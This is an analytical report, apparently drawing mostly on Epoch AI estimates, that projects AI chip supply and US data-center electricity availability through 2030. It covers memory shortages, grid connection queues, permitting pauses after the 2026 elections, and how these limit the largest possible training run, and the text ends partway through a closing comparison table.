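Epoch AI uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents for two different things. One is its median projection for the number of chips in a single developer's training run. The other is roughly how many chips would be needed worldwide to stay on trend, since a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP takes almost 20 million and one developer might get a fifth of the total. If a developer has 20% of the world's chips and uses 80% of them for training, the median projection implies a world total of about 625 million, so confusing the two figures causes a sixfold error.

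### Checking the projection against sales

The first forecasts that could be checked were too low. Epoch AI's report cited expectations that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. According to estimates Epoch AI published later, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year, along with some newer chips.

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They sold 2.7 times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024, which tripled the total. These figures are estimates based on revenue and analysts' reports. For most of the underlying estimates, which are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

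In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and companies were rushing to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

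Growth of 2.5-fold a year is roughly consistent with the 2024 projection, which counted only the number of dies and had it growing by 30% to 100% a year. The 2.5-fold figure also includes gains in performance per chip, which has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Dividing 2.5 by 1.6 gives growth of about 56% a year in the number of chips, close to the middle of the projected range. The division is rough, because the average chip sold doesn't improve at exactly the same rate as the newest chips.

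Sales by Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips (TPUs), are some evidence against a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's revenue from AI chips rose 221% in a year, to $16.7 billion in its third quarter, and that its chief executive said the business might double in 2027. But the world total is a better measure, because one supplier can gain sales at another's expense.

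The assumptions about how chips are divided among developers and used have been less accurate. OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the projected range. The assumption that 80% of compute goes to training also looks high. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, mentioned reports that about 60% goes to research and development, which includes experiments as well as the main training run. If AI's electricity use is a guide, training may take only about a third.

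The table below projects chip sales at three growth rates, starting from the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025. It also shows the largest training run, in FLOP, under each set of assumptions about how chips are shared. The figures don't account for chips being retired or for the time it takes to install new ones.

| Yearly growth in new capacity | World total at the end of 2029 | Largest run: 20% share, 80% for training | Largest run: 12.5% share, a third for training |
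|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 180 million | 2.6×10²⁹ | 0.7×10²⁹ |
| 2-fold | 420 million | 6.0×10²⁹ | 1.6×10²⁹ |
| 2.5-fold | 870 million | 12×10²⁹ | 3.2×10²⁹ |

If growth stays at 2.5-fold, there are enough chips for a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 in both columns. If it slows to twofold and the largest developers get no more than OpenAI's 2025 share, there are slightly too few. Assumptions about how chips are divided among developers change the estimate almost fourfold, nearly as much as the whole range of growth rates does, yet most public debate is about production.

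Leading developers are taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year. If the world total triples each year, they would have about 80% within five years. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production.

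That would slow growth in compute but not stop it. Epoch AI points out that the total number of chips in use can keep rising for years even if companies stop increasing their spending. Spending may be the harder limit. Companies were on course to spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers by late 2026. Epoch AI calculated that once the headroom is gone, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year.

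### The memory shortage

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest American chip designers were buying nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. Their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By then, memory had become scarcer than packaging.

New chips need much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 141 for the H200. Between 2024 and 2025, the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Spending on HBM grew this much even though American export controls had cut off China, a major buyer in 2024, leaving more for other buyers.

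In December 2025 an executive at Micron called the gap between supply and demand the most significant he had seen in 25 years. By May 2026 all three manufacturers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, which suggests that the shortage was also affecting buyers.

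HBM output was set to double or triple between 2023 and 2024, largely because manufacturers switched capacity from the ordinary memory used in phones, cars and game consoles. Demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of those markets in 2025. Manufacturers can switch only so much capacity, and Heim said in spring 2026 that they wanted to make more memory but lacked clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips.

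If memory stays scarce until 2030, the supply might support roughly twofold growth in new computing capacity each year, so the middle row of the table above is more appropriate than the bottom one. One analyst firm forecast that HBM output would grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. In 2025, new computing capacity grew 2.7-fold while the HBM market grew about 1.9-fold in dollars, so computing power per dollar of memory rose about 1.4-fold. Multiplying the two rates (1.45 × 1.4) gives the twofold figure, a rough estimate that assumes both rates continue. Changes in memory prices could move it considerably.

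Leading-edge wafers may become the next bottleneck. Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and AI companies will need a growing share of these wafers, which phone and computer makers also use.

### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

Customers have asked for far more chips than manufacturers were willing to plan for. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Heim's explanation is that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and ran it below about 80% of capacity. That is probably an exaggeration for a single factory, but an idle one is extremely expensive.

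Long lead times make this risk much worse because chipmakers have to guess demand four or five years ahead. Suppose demand for AI chips grows 56% a year, as it roughly has since 2024. A manufacturer might then build enough capacity for demand to be 7.4 times as large after four and a half years. If demand instead grew 40% a year, the new plants would run at only 61% of capacity. They would stay above 80% only if demand grew at least about 49% a year. Overestimating annual growth by about seven percentage points is therefore enough to get the manufacturer into trouble, and nobody can forecast AI demand that precisely.

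A maker of leading-edge wafers could sell some of its spare capacity to phone and computer companies. HBM and CoWoS have almost no buyers outside AI, so their makers have more reason to be cautious about adding capacity.

Chipmakers are still expanding. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would invest up to $56 billion that year. But its capacity has grown more slowly than its investment. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's investment grew about 15% a year, while its wafer capacity grew about 8%. Based on that relationship, Epoch AI estimated that even 50% annual growth in investment would raise wafer capacity by only about 27% a year.

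Customers can reduce chipmakers' risk by paying for new capacity themselves. Major customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines at SK Hynix and to buy the EUV machines for them. Although new lines would still take years to build, chipmakers should expand faster than they otherwise would if such deals become common, because customers would bear much of the loss if demand fell.

### What could ease the limit

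More AI chips could be made by using wafers that now go to phones and PCs. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, and AI chips are profitable enough for them to outbid other buyers. One customer can take most of a production process's output, as Apple did in 2023 with around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output. Epoch AI estimated that if TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nanometers and below for AI chips, the largest possible training run would be about ten times larger.

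This would take effect gradually. If AI's use of wafers grows 56% a year and leading-edge output grows 5% to 20%, AI would use half of all leading-edge wafers sometime between 2029 and 2031. A larger share of wafers would not relieve a shortage of memory or packaging, and the factor of ten depends on manufacturers having solved both.

**Designs that need less memory.** Designers could put less HBM on each chip so that the same supply is enough for more chips. This would mostly hurt performance in inference, which is often limited by how fast memory can feed the processor, whereas training is usually limited by the speed of the processor itself. Recent designs have instead put more HBM on each chip, and reversing that would take at least a year of design work before production could start.

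Huawei makes AI chips through a separate production chain because export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Its chips made up about 6% of AI chips sold in 2025. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

New chip designers don't necessarily add much to the total supply of AI chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip. A company that designs its own chips may pay less than Nvidia charges, but if TSMC makes them, they compete with other companies' chips for the same wafers and packaging lines.

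### Common errors

The most common mistake in these estimates is probably counting chips instead of computing power. In the first quarter of 2024, Google bought about 416,000 of its TPU v5e chips, three quarters of the number of H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold, but Google's chips had only 15% as much computing power in total. The mistake is easy to miss in the totals for the end of 2025, when companies had sold roughly 20 million AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. Those totals match because older, weaker chips happened to balance newer, stronger ones. They will diverge as computing power grows much faster than the number of chips.

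Treating announced capacity as output also leads to large errors. In 2023, TSMC opened a packaging plant that could process up to 83,000 wafers a month at full capacity. More than two years later, TSMC's total CoWoS capacity was still below that. Broadcom has arranged financing partners for more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, but the first $35 billion went to a 1-gigawatt project. An estimate should give full weight to equipment that is installed or under construction, and less to capacity that has only been announced.

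Other errors come from using the wrong growth rate or total:

- Someone who extrapolated the sixfold growth of 2023 for two more years would have overestimated new capacity nearly sixfold.
- The total amount of computing power and the amount added each year can grow at different rates. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 describes the total and includes the surge of 2023, so it isn't evidence that sales are growing that fast now.
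- Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. With a three-month wait for installation, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 become 16 million in use, and with six months they become 12 million.

H100-equivalents can also understate growth in the capacity to run models, because they measure arithmetic speed but not memory speed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure is better for judging whether there will be enough chips to do much of the world's paid work, and the second is better for estimating the size of the largest training run.

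## Estimating how much electricity can reach data centers

Chips can't run without electricity, so a forecast of AI progress also has to cover power supply. The power needed for a training run is easy to calculate, but how much a developer can get in time is harder to estimate. It depends on equipment deliveries, grid rules and local politics, and the most commonly quoted totals include many projects that nobody will build.

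### How much power a training run needs

Epoch AI's 2024 calculation starts with the 27 MW that Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B (16,000 chips at 1,700 watts each). A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. If nothing else changed, it would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of the power that the United States generated on average in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down:

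- **Better chips.** The number of operations a chip can do per watt grew about 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. Six more years at that rate give a factor of about 4.
- **Lower precision.** Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles the work done per watt.
- **Longer training.** Runs have been getting 20% longer each year, which makes them three times as long by 2030. The same work then needs a third of the power at any moment.

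Together these make the run 24 times less power-hungry, and 136 GW divided by 24 is about 6 GW.

The length of the run deserves the most attention because the developer chooses it. A 300-day run would need about 4 GW, while a 72-day run, the length of Meta's, would need 17 GW. Developers have a reason to keep runs short, since better methods keep appearing during a long run. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity industry research institute EPRI, later estimated 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030. Changing only the length of the run gives almost the same range.

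AI companies also need power for experiments and inference. EPRI put AI's total demand at about 5 GW in 2025 and said it could exceed 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. A 6 GW training run is consistent with that total. If the largest developer has a third of the country's AI power and uses a third of its share for training, the total would be 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 GW.

Gigawatts measure power at one moment, while terawatt-hours measure energy used over time. A 6 GW run at full power for 216 days would use about 31 terawatt-hours. That is over a third of what 403 large US data centers used in a year, according to an estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). But supplying 6 GW all at once where the chips are, including on the hottest afternoons, is usually harder than supplying that much energy over a year.

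### Five ways to get the power

Most of the figures in this table come from Epoch AI's 2024 study. The figure for the grid connection wait is a 2026 estimate by the research firm Bernstein, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*. The solar figure is a rough calculation, shown below.

| Route | Lead time | Cost | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
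| Grid connection | 3 to 4 years in the busiest markets | about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus deposits and upgrades | studies, transformers, new power lines |
| On-site gas | under 2 years to build, plus any wait for turbines | about $900 per kilowatt to build and 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to run | turbines, pipelines, air permits |
| Solar with batteries | under 2 years to build | roughly $8,600 per kilowatt of steady supply | land, batteries, long cloudy spells |
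| Nuclear | probably after 2030 for a new large plant | depends on the contract | few existing plants have output left to sell |
| Several smaller sites | the wait at the slowest site | small compared with the chips | every site still needs its own power |

**Grid connection.** Power plants and large electricity users both have to wait for approval to connect to the grid. US power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating, according to research cited in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The wait for power plants affects data centers indirectly, because utilities generally won't connect a customer they can't reliably serve. Data center developers typically ask for power within two years.

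PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. In November 2026 it asked federal regulators to let it study new power plants and large new electricity users together in one 12-month process, which it said should be twice as fast as the current one. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027. The first studies would then finish around the end of 2028. Construction would come after that, so the change may not add much power before 2030.

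Utilities also want large commitments before they reserve capacity. From January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year contracts and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). For a 1 GW data center, the collateral could be $1.5 billion. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) compares ten utilities' terms for large users. Eight of them charge for 70% to 90% of the contracted power over 10 to 20 years, whether or not the customer uses it.

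**On-site gas.** Those terms give developers more reason to build their own plants. Data centers that plan to generate some or all of their power on site are fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026). Gas is the most common choice, at 48% of site capacity where developers have disclosed their plans, compared with 38% for renewables and batteries, according to DCNN's *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (2026).

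The United States added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. Building at that rate again would be enough for AI's expected growth if most of the new capacity went to data centers. But buyers of large turbines faced waits of several years in 2025, and the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, has named pipelines as another obstacle. On-site gas plants also add emissions and need an air permit, which a state can refuse.

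**Solar with batteries.** If solar panels average 20% of their rated output, supplying one kilowatt steadily takes 5 kilowatts of panels, plus about 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the hours without enough sun. At assumed prices of $1 per watt for installed panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, this system would cost about $8,600. It would still need backup for long cloudy spells, and most developers would probably use gas or the grid. Batteries are also in short supply, and US companies depend on Chinese components for them (Sims 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*).

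**Nuclear.** No full-scale nuclear plant was under construction in the United States in 2024, so new ones are unlikely to supply much by 2030. Developers have turned to existing plants instead. Amazon planned to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania. Federal regulators rejected the arrangement, and Amazon went back to an ordinary power purchase contract, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power*. Another option is to restart a closed reactor, as Constellation Energy is doing at Three Mile Island (Mondaq, *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, 2026), but there are few such reactors.

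**Training across several sites.** A developer can also divide one training run among data centers in different places. Training splits the data into batches, and the sites have to exchange results only after each batch. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center.

Epoch AI estimates that distance would not prevent a training run from being split across US data centers. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop linking the major ones. Each update to the model takes two trips around the loop, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. If each update uses a batch of 60 million tokens, the run could reach about 6×10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the size expected in 2030.

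The capacity of the links is a tighter limit. With one of the best network switches of 2024, each update to a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, and the largest possible 300-day run would be 3×10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to use faster switches, and many of them in parallel, by 2030. That would raise the limit to between 3×10²⁹ and 2×10³¹ FLOP, enough for a training run as large as the trend predicts.

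Splitting a training run across sites lets a developer use six 1 GW connections instead of one 6 GW connection, though it doesn't add to the electricity supply. This is an advantage because, as NextEra's head said in 2024, sites for 1 GW exist but a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. Epoch AI expected a single campus to get 1 to 5 GW by 2030.

Current sites are well short of this. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle is building for OpenAI, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, or about 0.6 GW, as Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

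### Why money alone may not be enough

Power is cheap compared with the chips that use it. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that enough gas plant capacity to run one would cost $1,500 to $4,000 to build, depending on whether the plant captured its carbon, and about $2,000 to operate. Even if developers had to pay for every new power plant themselves, their hardware costs would rise by only about 20%. That increase would reach 40% by 2030, because computing power per dollar is growing faster than computing power per watt.

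Waiting for power costs a data center developer much more than the power itself. Nieboer estimates that a data center that has its chips but no power loses $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt in a year. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $0.9 million per megawatt, so even the low estimate of that loss would pay for the plant nine times over. It would also roughly pay for the solar panels and batteries in the calculation above. Developers should therefore be willing to pay very high prices to get power sooner.

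Paying more doesn't quickly produce more equipment, though. Bernstein put the wait for high-voltage transformers and switchgear at 80 to 100 weeks in 2026. Epoch AI described waits of up to two years for transformers in 2024, so this shortage has lasted despite strong demand. New transmission lines typically take about ten years. When one company pays extra for a transformer already in production, another company gets its transformer later, and total supply stays the same until factories expand.

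Skilled labor is scarce for a similar reason. US electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years, and Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that the industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Bernstein estimates that data center construction costs per megawatt have risen 20% to 25% since 2023, partly because of specialized labor.

Regional grids are short of generating capacity too. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028, according to the magazine Works in Progress. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to cover its projected demand. More spending can fix this eventually, but Epoch AI allowed three to five years for new supply, and a company that starts looking in late 2026 for power it needs in 2028 can't wait that long.

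### Data centers that cut their use at peak hours

A grid has to be large enough for its busiest hours, so most of the time it has capacity to spare. A data center that can use less electricity during the busiest hours may therefore be able to connect before new power plants and lines are ready.

Suppose a utility can fully supply a data center for 99% of the year, and the data center shuts down for the other 88 hours. On Nieboer's figures, leaving the chips idle for those hours would cost about $84,000 to $147,000 per megawatt, a hundredth of the cost of leaving them idle for a year while waiting for a full connection.

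The industry has traditionally promised much higher reliability. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* gives 99.982% as the most common standard, which allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year. Even the loosest standard allows about 29 hours. Training can tolerate more downtime than that because a developer can save progress and resume later. Inference is harder to interrupt because customers are waiting, although a company with spare capacity in another region can send some requests there.

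More than 45 companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, have joined EPRI's program on flexible data centers, which has field demonstrations in North Carolina, Arizona and Paris. Grid rules are also changing. Texas requires new large users to accept being cut off in an emergency, and PJM has proposed a service for customers who don't need guaranteed supply. Six regional grid operators have filed new rules for large users in response to federal orders that required them to address five issues, including flexible service, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

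Flexibility is probably the cheapest way to connect more data centers before 2030. It can't help a site whose electrical transformers haven't arrived, and it helps less as data centers become a larger share of demand, because the grid then has fewer hours with spare capacity.

### Permission to build and connect

A developer with enough money and equipment still needs permission from the grid operator, the state's environmental regulator and often a city or county. Permission became much harder to get in the United States in 2026.

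Texas, which has the most planned capacity, made the largest change. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the ERCOT grid until an audit was complete. Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BNEF had warned the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers.

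The permit pause lasted about two months. The regulator resumed reviews in mid-November, after ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the first new permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The pause did not stop all construction. Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over* quotes a Houston Chronicle review of 14 projects, which found that at least six had moved forward during the pause.

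The separate pause on grid connections was still in force in early December. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the state's utility commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

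Rystad Energy expects a new permit pause to delay about 3 GW if it lasts until September 2027, and more than 10 GW if it lasts another year. Both figures are far below BNEF's 49.8 GW. Most of the gap is probably because Rystad Energy starts from the capacity it expects companies to build, which excludes most speculative projects. Rystad Energy's estimates are better for AI timelines, because delaying a project that would never have been built doesn't affect AI.

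The elections showed that opposition reaches well beyond Texas. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. At least 14 municipalities in Ohio passed bans or restrictions. In one of them, the small city of Trenton, 80% of voters backed a ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

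Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centers. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned data center capacity, or 41% of the national total, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. New York already has a one-year ban on large data centers, according to the Associated Press' *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026). Party control doesn't reliably predict these policies. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) reported that both candidates for governor in Ohio proposed halting approvals.

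The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*. Anyone using this figure should discount it heavily:

- Much of the planned capacity was never likely to be built. Rystad Energy expects 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030. At the same rate, only about 77 GW of Orennia's 191 GW would have opened anyway.
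- Many of the likeliest projects already have their approvals. Rystad Energy finds that 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval, which is about 19 GW if the percentage applies to the whole 121 GW.
- Most of the winning candidates promised pauses and new conditions, so a delay is more likely than a cancellation.

Near-term supply is safer still. About 86 GW was under construction across the country in November, and 22.5 GW of it was three-quarters complete, according to a research note quoted in Dabbs's *The election's data center glitch*. Projects planned for 2029 and later, whose developers have yet to secure approvals and power, are at greater risk.

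The federal government has mostly pushed the other way. President Trump called the Texas pause "a mistake", according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). In January his administration and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for $15 billion of new power plants. Data centers would guarantee the plants' revenue whether or not they used the power, as Heatmap's *How Trump Made an Electricity Price Deal With Democrats* explains.

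In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large electricity users. According to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026), the order didn't go as far as the administration wanted, and it left states to decide where data centers can be built. Federal support can therefore speed up a grid connection, but it can't easily overturn a state moratorium. Congress is considering a bill that would give FERC more authority over connections (WilmerHale, *Data Centers And The 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

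In October, FERC also blocked most of a PJM plan to ration power by cutting off large users that had not brought matching new generation. It ruled that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision spared data centers a special risk of losing power, but PJM expects a shortfall from 2027 and now has no agreed way to decide who loses power first (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). That could make states and utilities more reluctant to approve new data centers.

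### Building abroad

If the United States can't supply enough power, developers can build some data centers elsewhere. Gulf states are offering energy and capital. But moving abroad isn't necessarily faster. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), US projects move faster than those in most other countries, and almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Frankfurt and London have the same three- to four-year queues as Northern Virginia.

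The Gulf has its own risks. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. It seems reasonable to count foreign sites already under construction and give little weight to the rest.

### How late projects have been

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the data center projects due that year would be late, mainly because of power constraints and equipment shortages. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been delayed, and that developers had quietly changed the target date for another 10%. Comparing openings only with the latest published dates would miss these changes.

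The forecast for 2026 may have been too optimistic. About 16 GW was due to open that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and building typically takes 12 to 18 months. If those figures were right, nearly 70% of the capacity would not open in 2026. In July Patrizio reported figures from another firm, Currence, but they match Sightline's so closely that they probably come from the same data. They are therefore weak evidence of what changed after February.

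A full count for 2026 isn't possible until the year is over, but the other evidence also suggests long delays. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than it expects political pauses to delay. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50% to 60% of projects would miss the one- to two-year schedules their developers want.

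The percentage of late projects says nothing about how late they are. Suppose 40% of each year's planned capacity opens exactly one year late. With 16 GW planned for 2026 and 25 GW for 2027, the capacity that opens in 2027 is:

0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 16 = 21.4 GW

That is 86% of the plan, so a delay rate that sounds severe removes only about a seventh of the year's new capacity. The loss would be much larger if the late projects took three years instead of one, so a forecaster should check how long delays last as well as how often they occur.

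### Why queue totals overstate demand

The most common error in these estimates is treating a connection queue as a forecast. Developers had asked ERCOT to connect 474 GW by November 2026, more than five times its grid's record demand. Kern reports that the chair of the Texas utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

One reason is that developers submit more requests than they need. A company that wants one data center may apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Texas now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within the state, prove that they control a site, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. Requests in other states can still overlap with those in Texas.

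Nieboer points out that a queue can grow because building has become harder. A developer that needs five sites has to propose ten if half of its proposals succeed, and twenty if only a quarter do. The queue doubles, but the developer will use the same amount of electricity. Anyone who takes the longer queue as a sign of higher demand would get the effect of the 2026 elections backwards.

A better estimate discounts each project according to its stage. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) does this in its scenarios. The low scenario counts most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario counts all projects under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning.

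A region with 100 GW of requests might have 10 GW under construction, 20 GW in advanced planning and 70 GW at an early stage. If "most" means 90%, the low scenario gives 9 + 5 = 14 GW. The medium scenario gives 10 + 15 + 7 = 32 GW, which is still less than a third of the total requested.

Growth rates can also mislead, because data centers start from a much smaller base than the grid. Arshad reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that power to data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown 2%. Data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds demand equal to only about 1% of that capacity in a year. Gramlich says that other new uses account for about half of demand growth, which brings the total to about 2%, roughly what the grid has been adding. But after five more years at 19%, data centers alone would need more new capacity each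 year than 2% growth provides.

### How much power one developer could have in 2030

Epoch AI estimated that 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW, would be available for one training run in 2030. It started with 40 GW of US data center capacity in 2024 and assumed 15% annual growth, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. It then subtracted 60 GW for uses other than AI, leaving 30 GW. It assumed that the largest developer would get a third of that and use 80% of its share for training.

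The assumption of 15% growth now looks low. Cleanview counted 62.7 GW of data centers operating in the United States in autumn 2026, which growth at that rate from 40 GW would not have reached until 2027. The two counts may differ in what they include. But Rystad Energy expects about 177 GW by the end of 2029, or 170 GW with long pauses in Texas, which is too far above the 15% growth path for different definitions alone to explain.

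EPRI forecasts that data centers will use 9% of US electricity in 2030 in its low scenario, 13% in its medium scenario and 17% at the top of its range. The table converts these shares into capacity using average US generation in 2023, which was 477 GW. It also assumes that data centers use about half of their rated capacity on average, as Epoch AI estimated. Without that assumption, the table would understate EPRI's figures by about half. The last two columns show the power for one training run if the largest developer has a third of AI capacity and uses either 80% or a third of its share for training.

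| Forecast for about 2030 | US data center capacity | Left for AI | One run, 80% for training | One run, a third for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, low | 86 GW | 26 GW | 7 GW | 3 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 90 GW | 30 GW | 8 GW | 3 GW |
| EPRI, medium | 124 GW | 64 GW | 17 GW | 7 GW |
| EPRI, top of range | 162 GW | 102 GW | 27 GW | 11 GW |
| Rystad Energy | 177 GW | 117 GW | 31 GW | 13 GW |

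A 6 GW run is possible in every row if the developer uses 80% of its power for training. If it uses only a third, it has about half the power it needs under the two lowest forecasts. At the recent growth rate of power demand, that is a shortfall of about a year. A 16 GW run is possible only if the developer uses a high share of its power for training and the available power at least matches the medium forecast.

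AI companies would have to spread each of these runs over several sites, since few campuses are likely to exceed 5 GW by 2030. The estimates also depend on the 60 GW set aside for other uses, a figure from 2024. If AI companies outbid other customers for some of that capacity, the estimates in the low rows would improve the most.

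## Finding which limit binds first

The estimates so far are in tokens, H100-equivalents and gigawatts. To compare them, a forecaster converts each into the largest training run it would support in a given year. The input that supports the smallest run is the binding limit.

### The 2024 comparison

Epoch AI did this in 2024 for training runs in 2030 and added a fourth limit, the delay when chips communicate with each other. The last column below shows the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, not Epoch AI's own median, which for chips was slightly higher, at 9×10²⁹ FLOP.

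| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ | 5×10²⁸ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2×10²⁹ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 7×10²⁹ |
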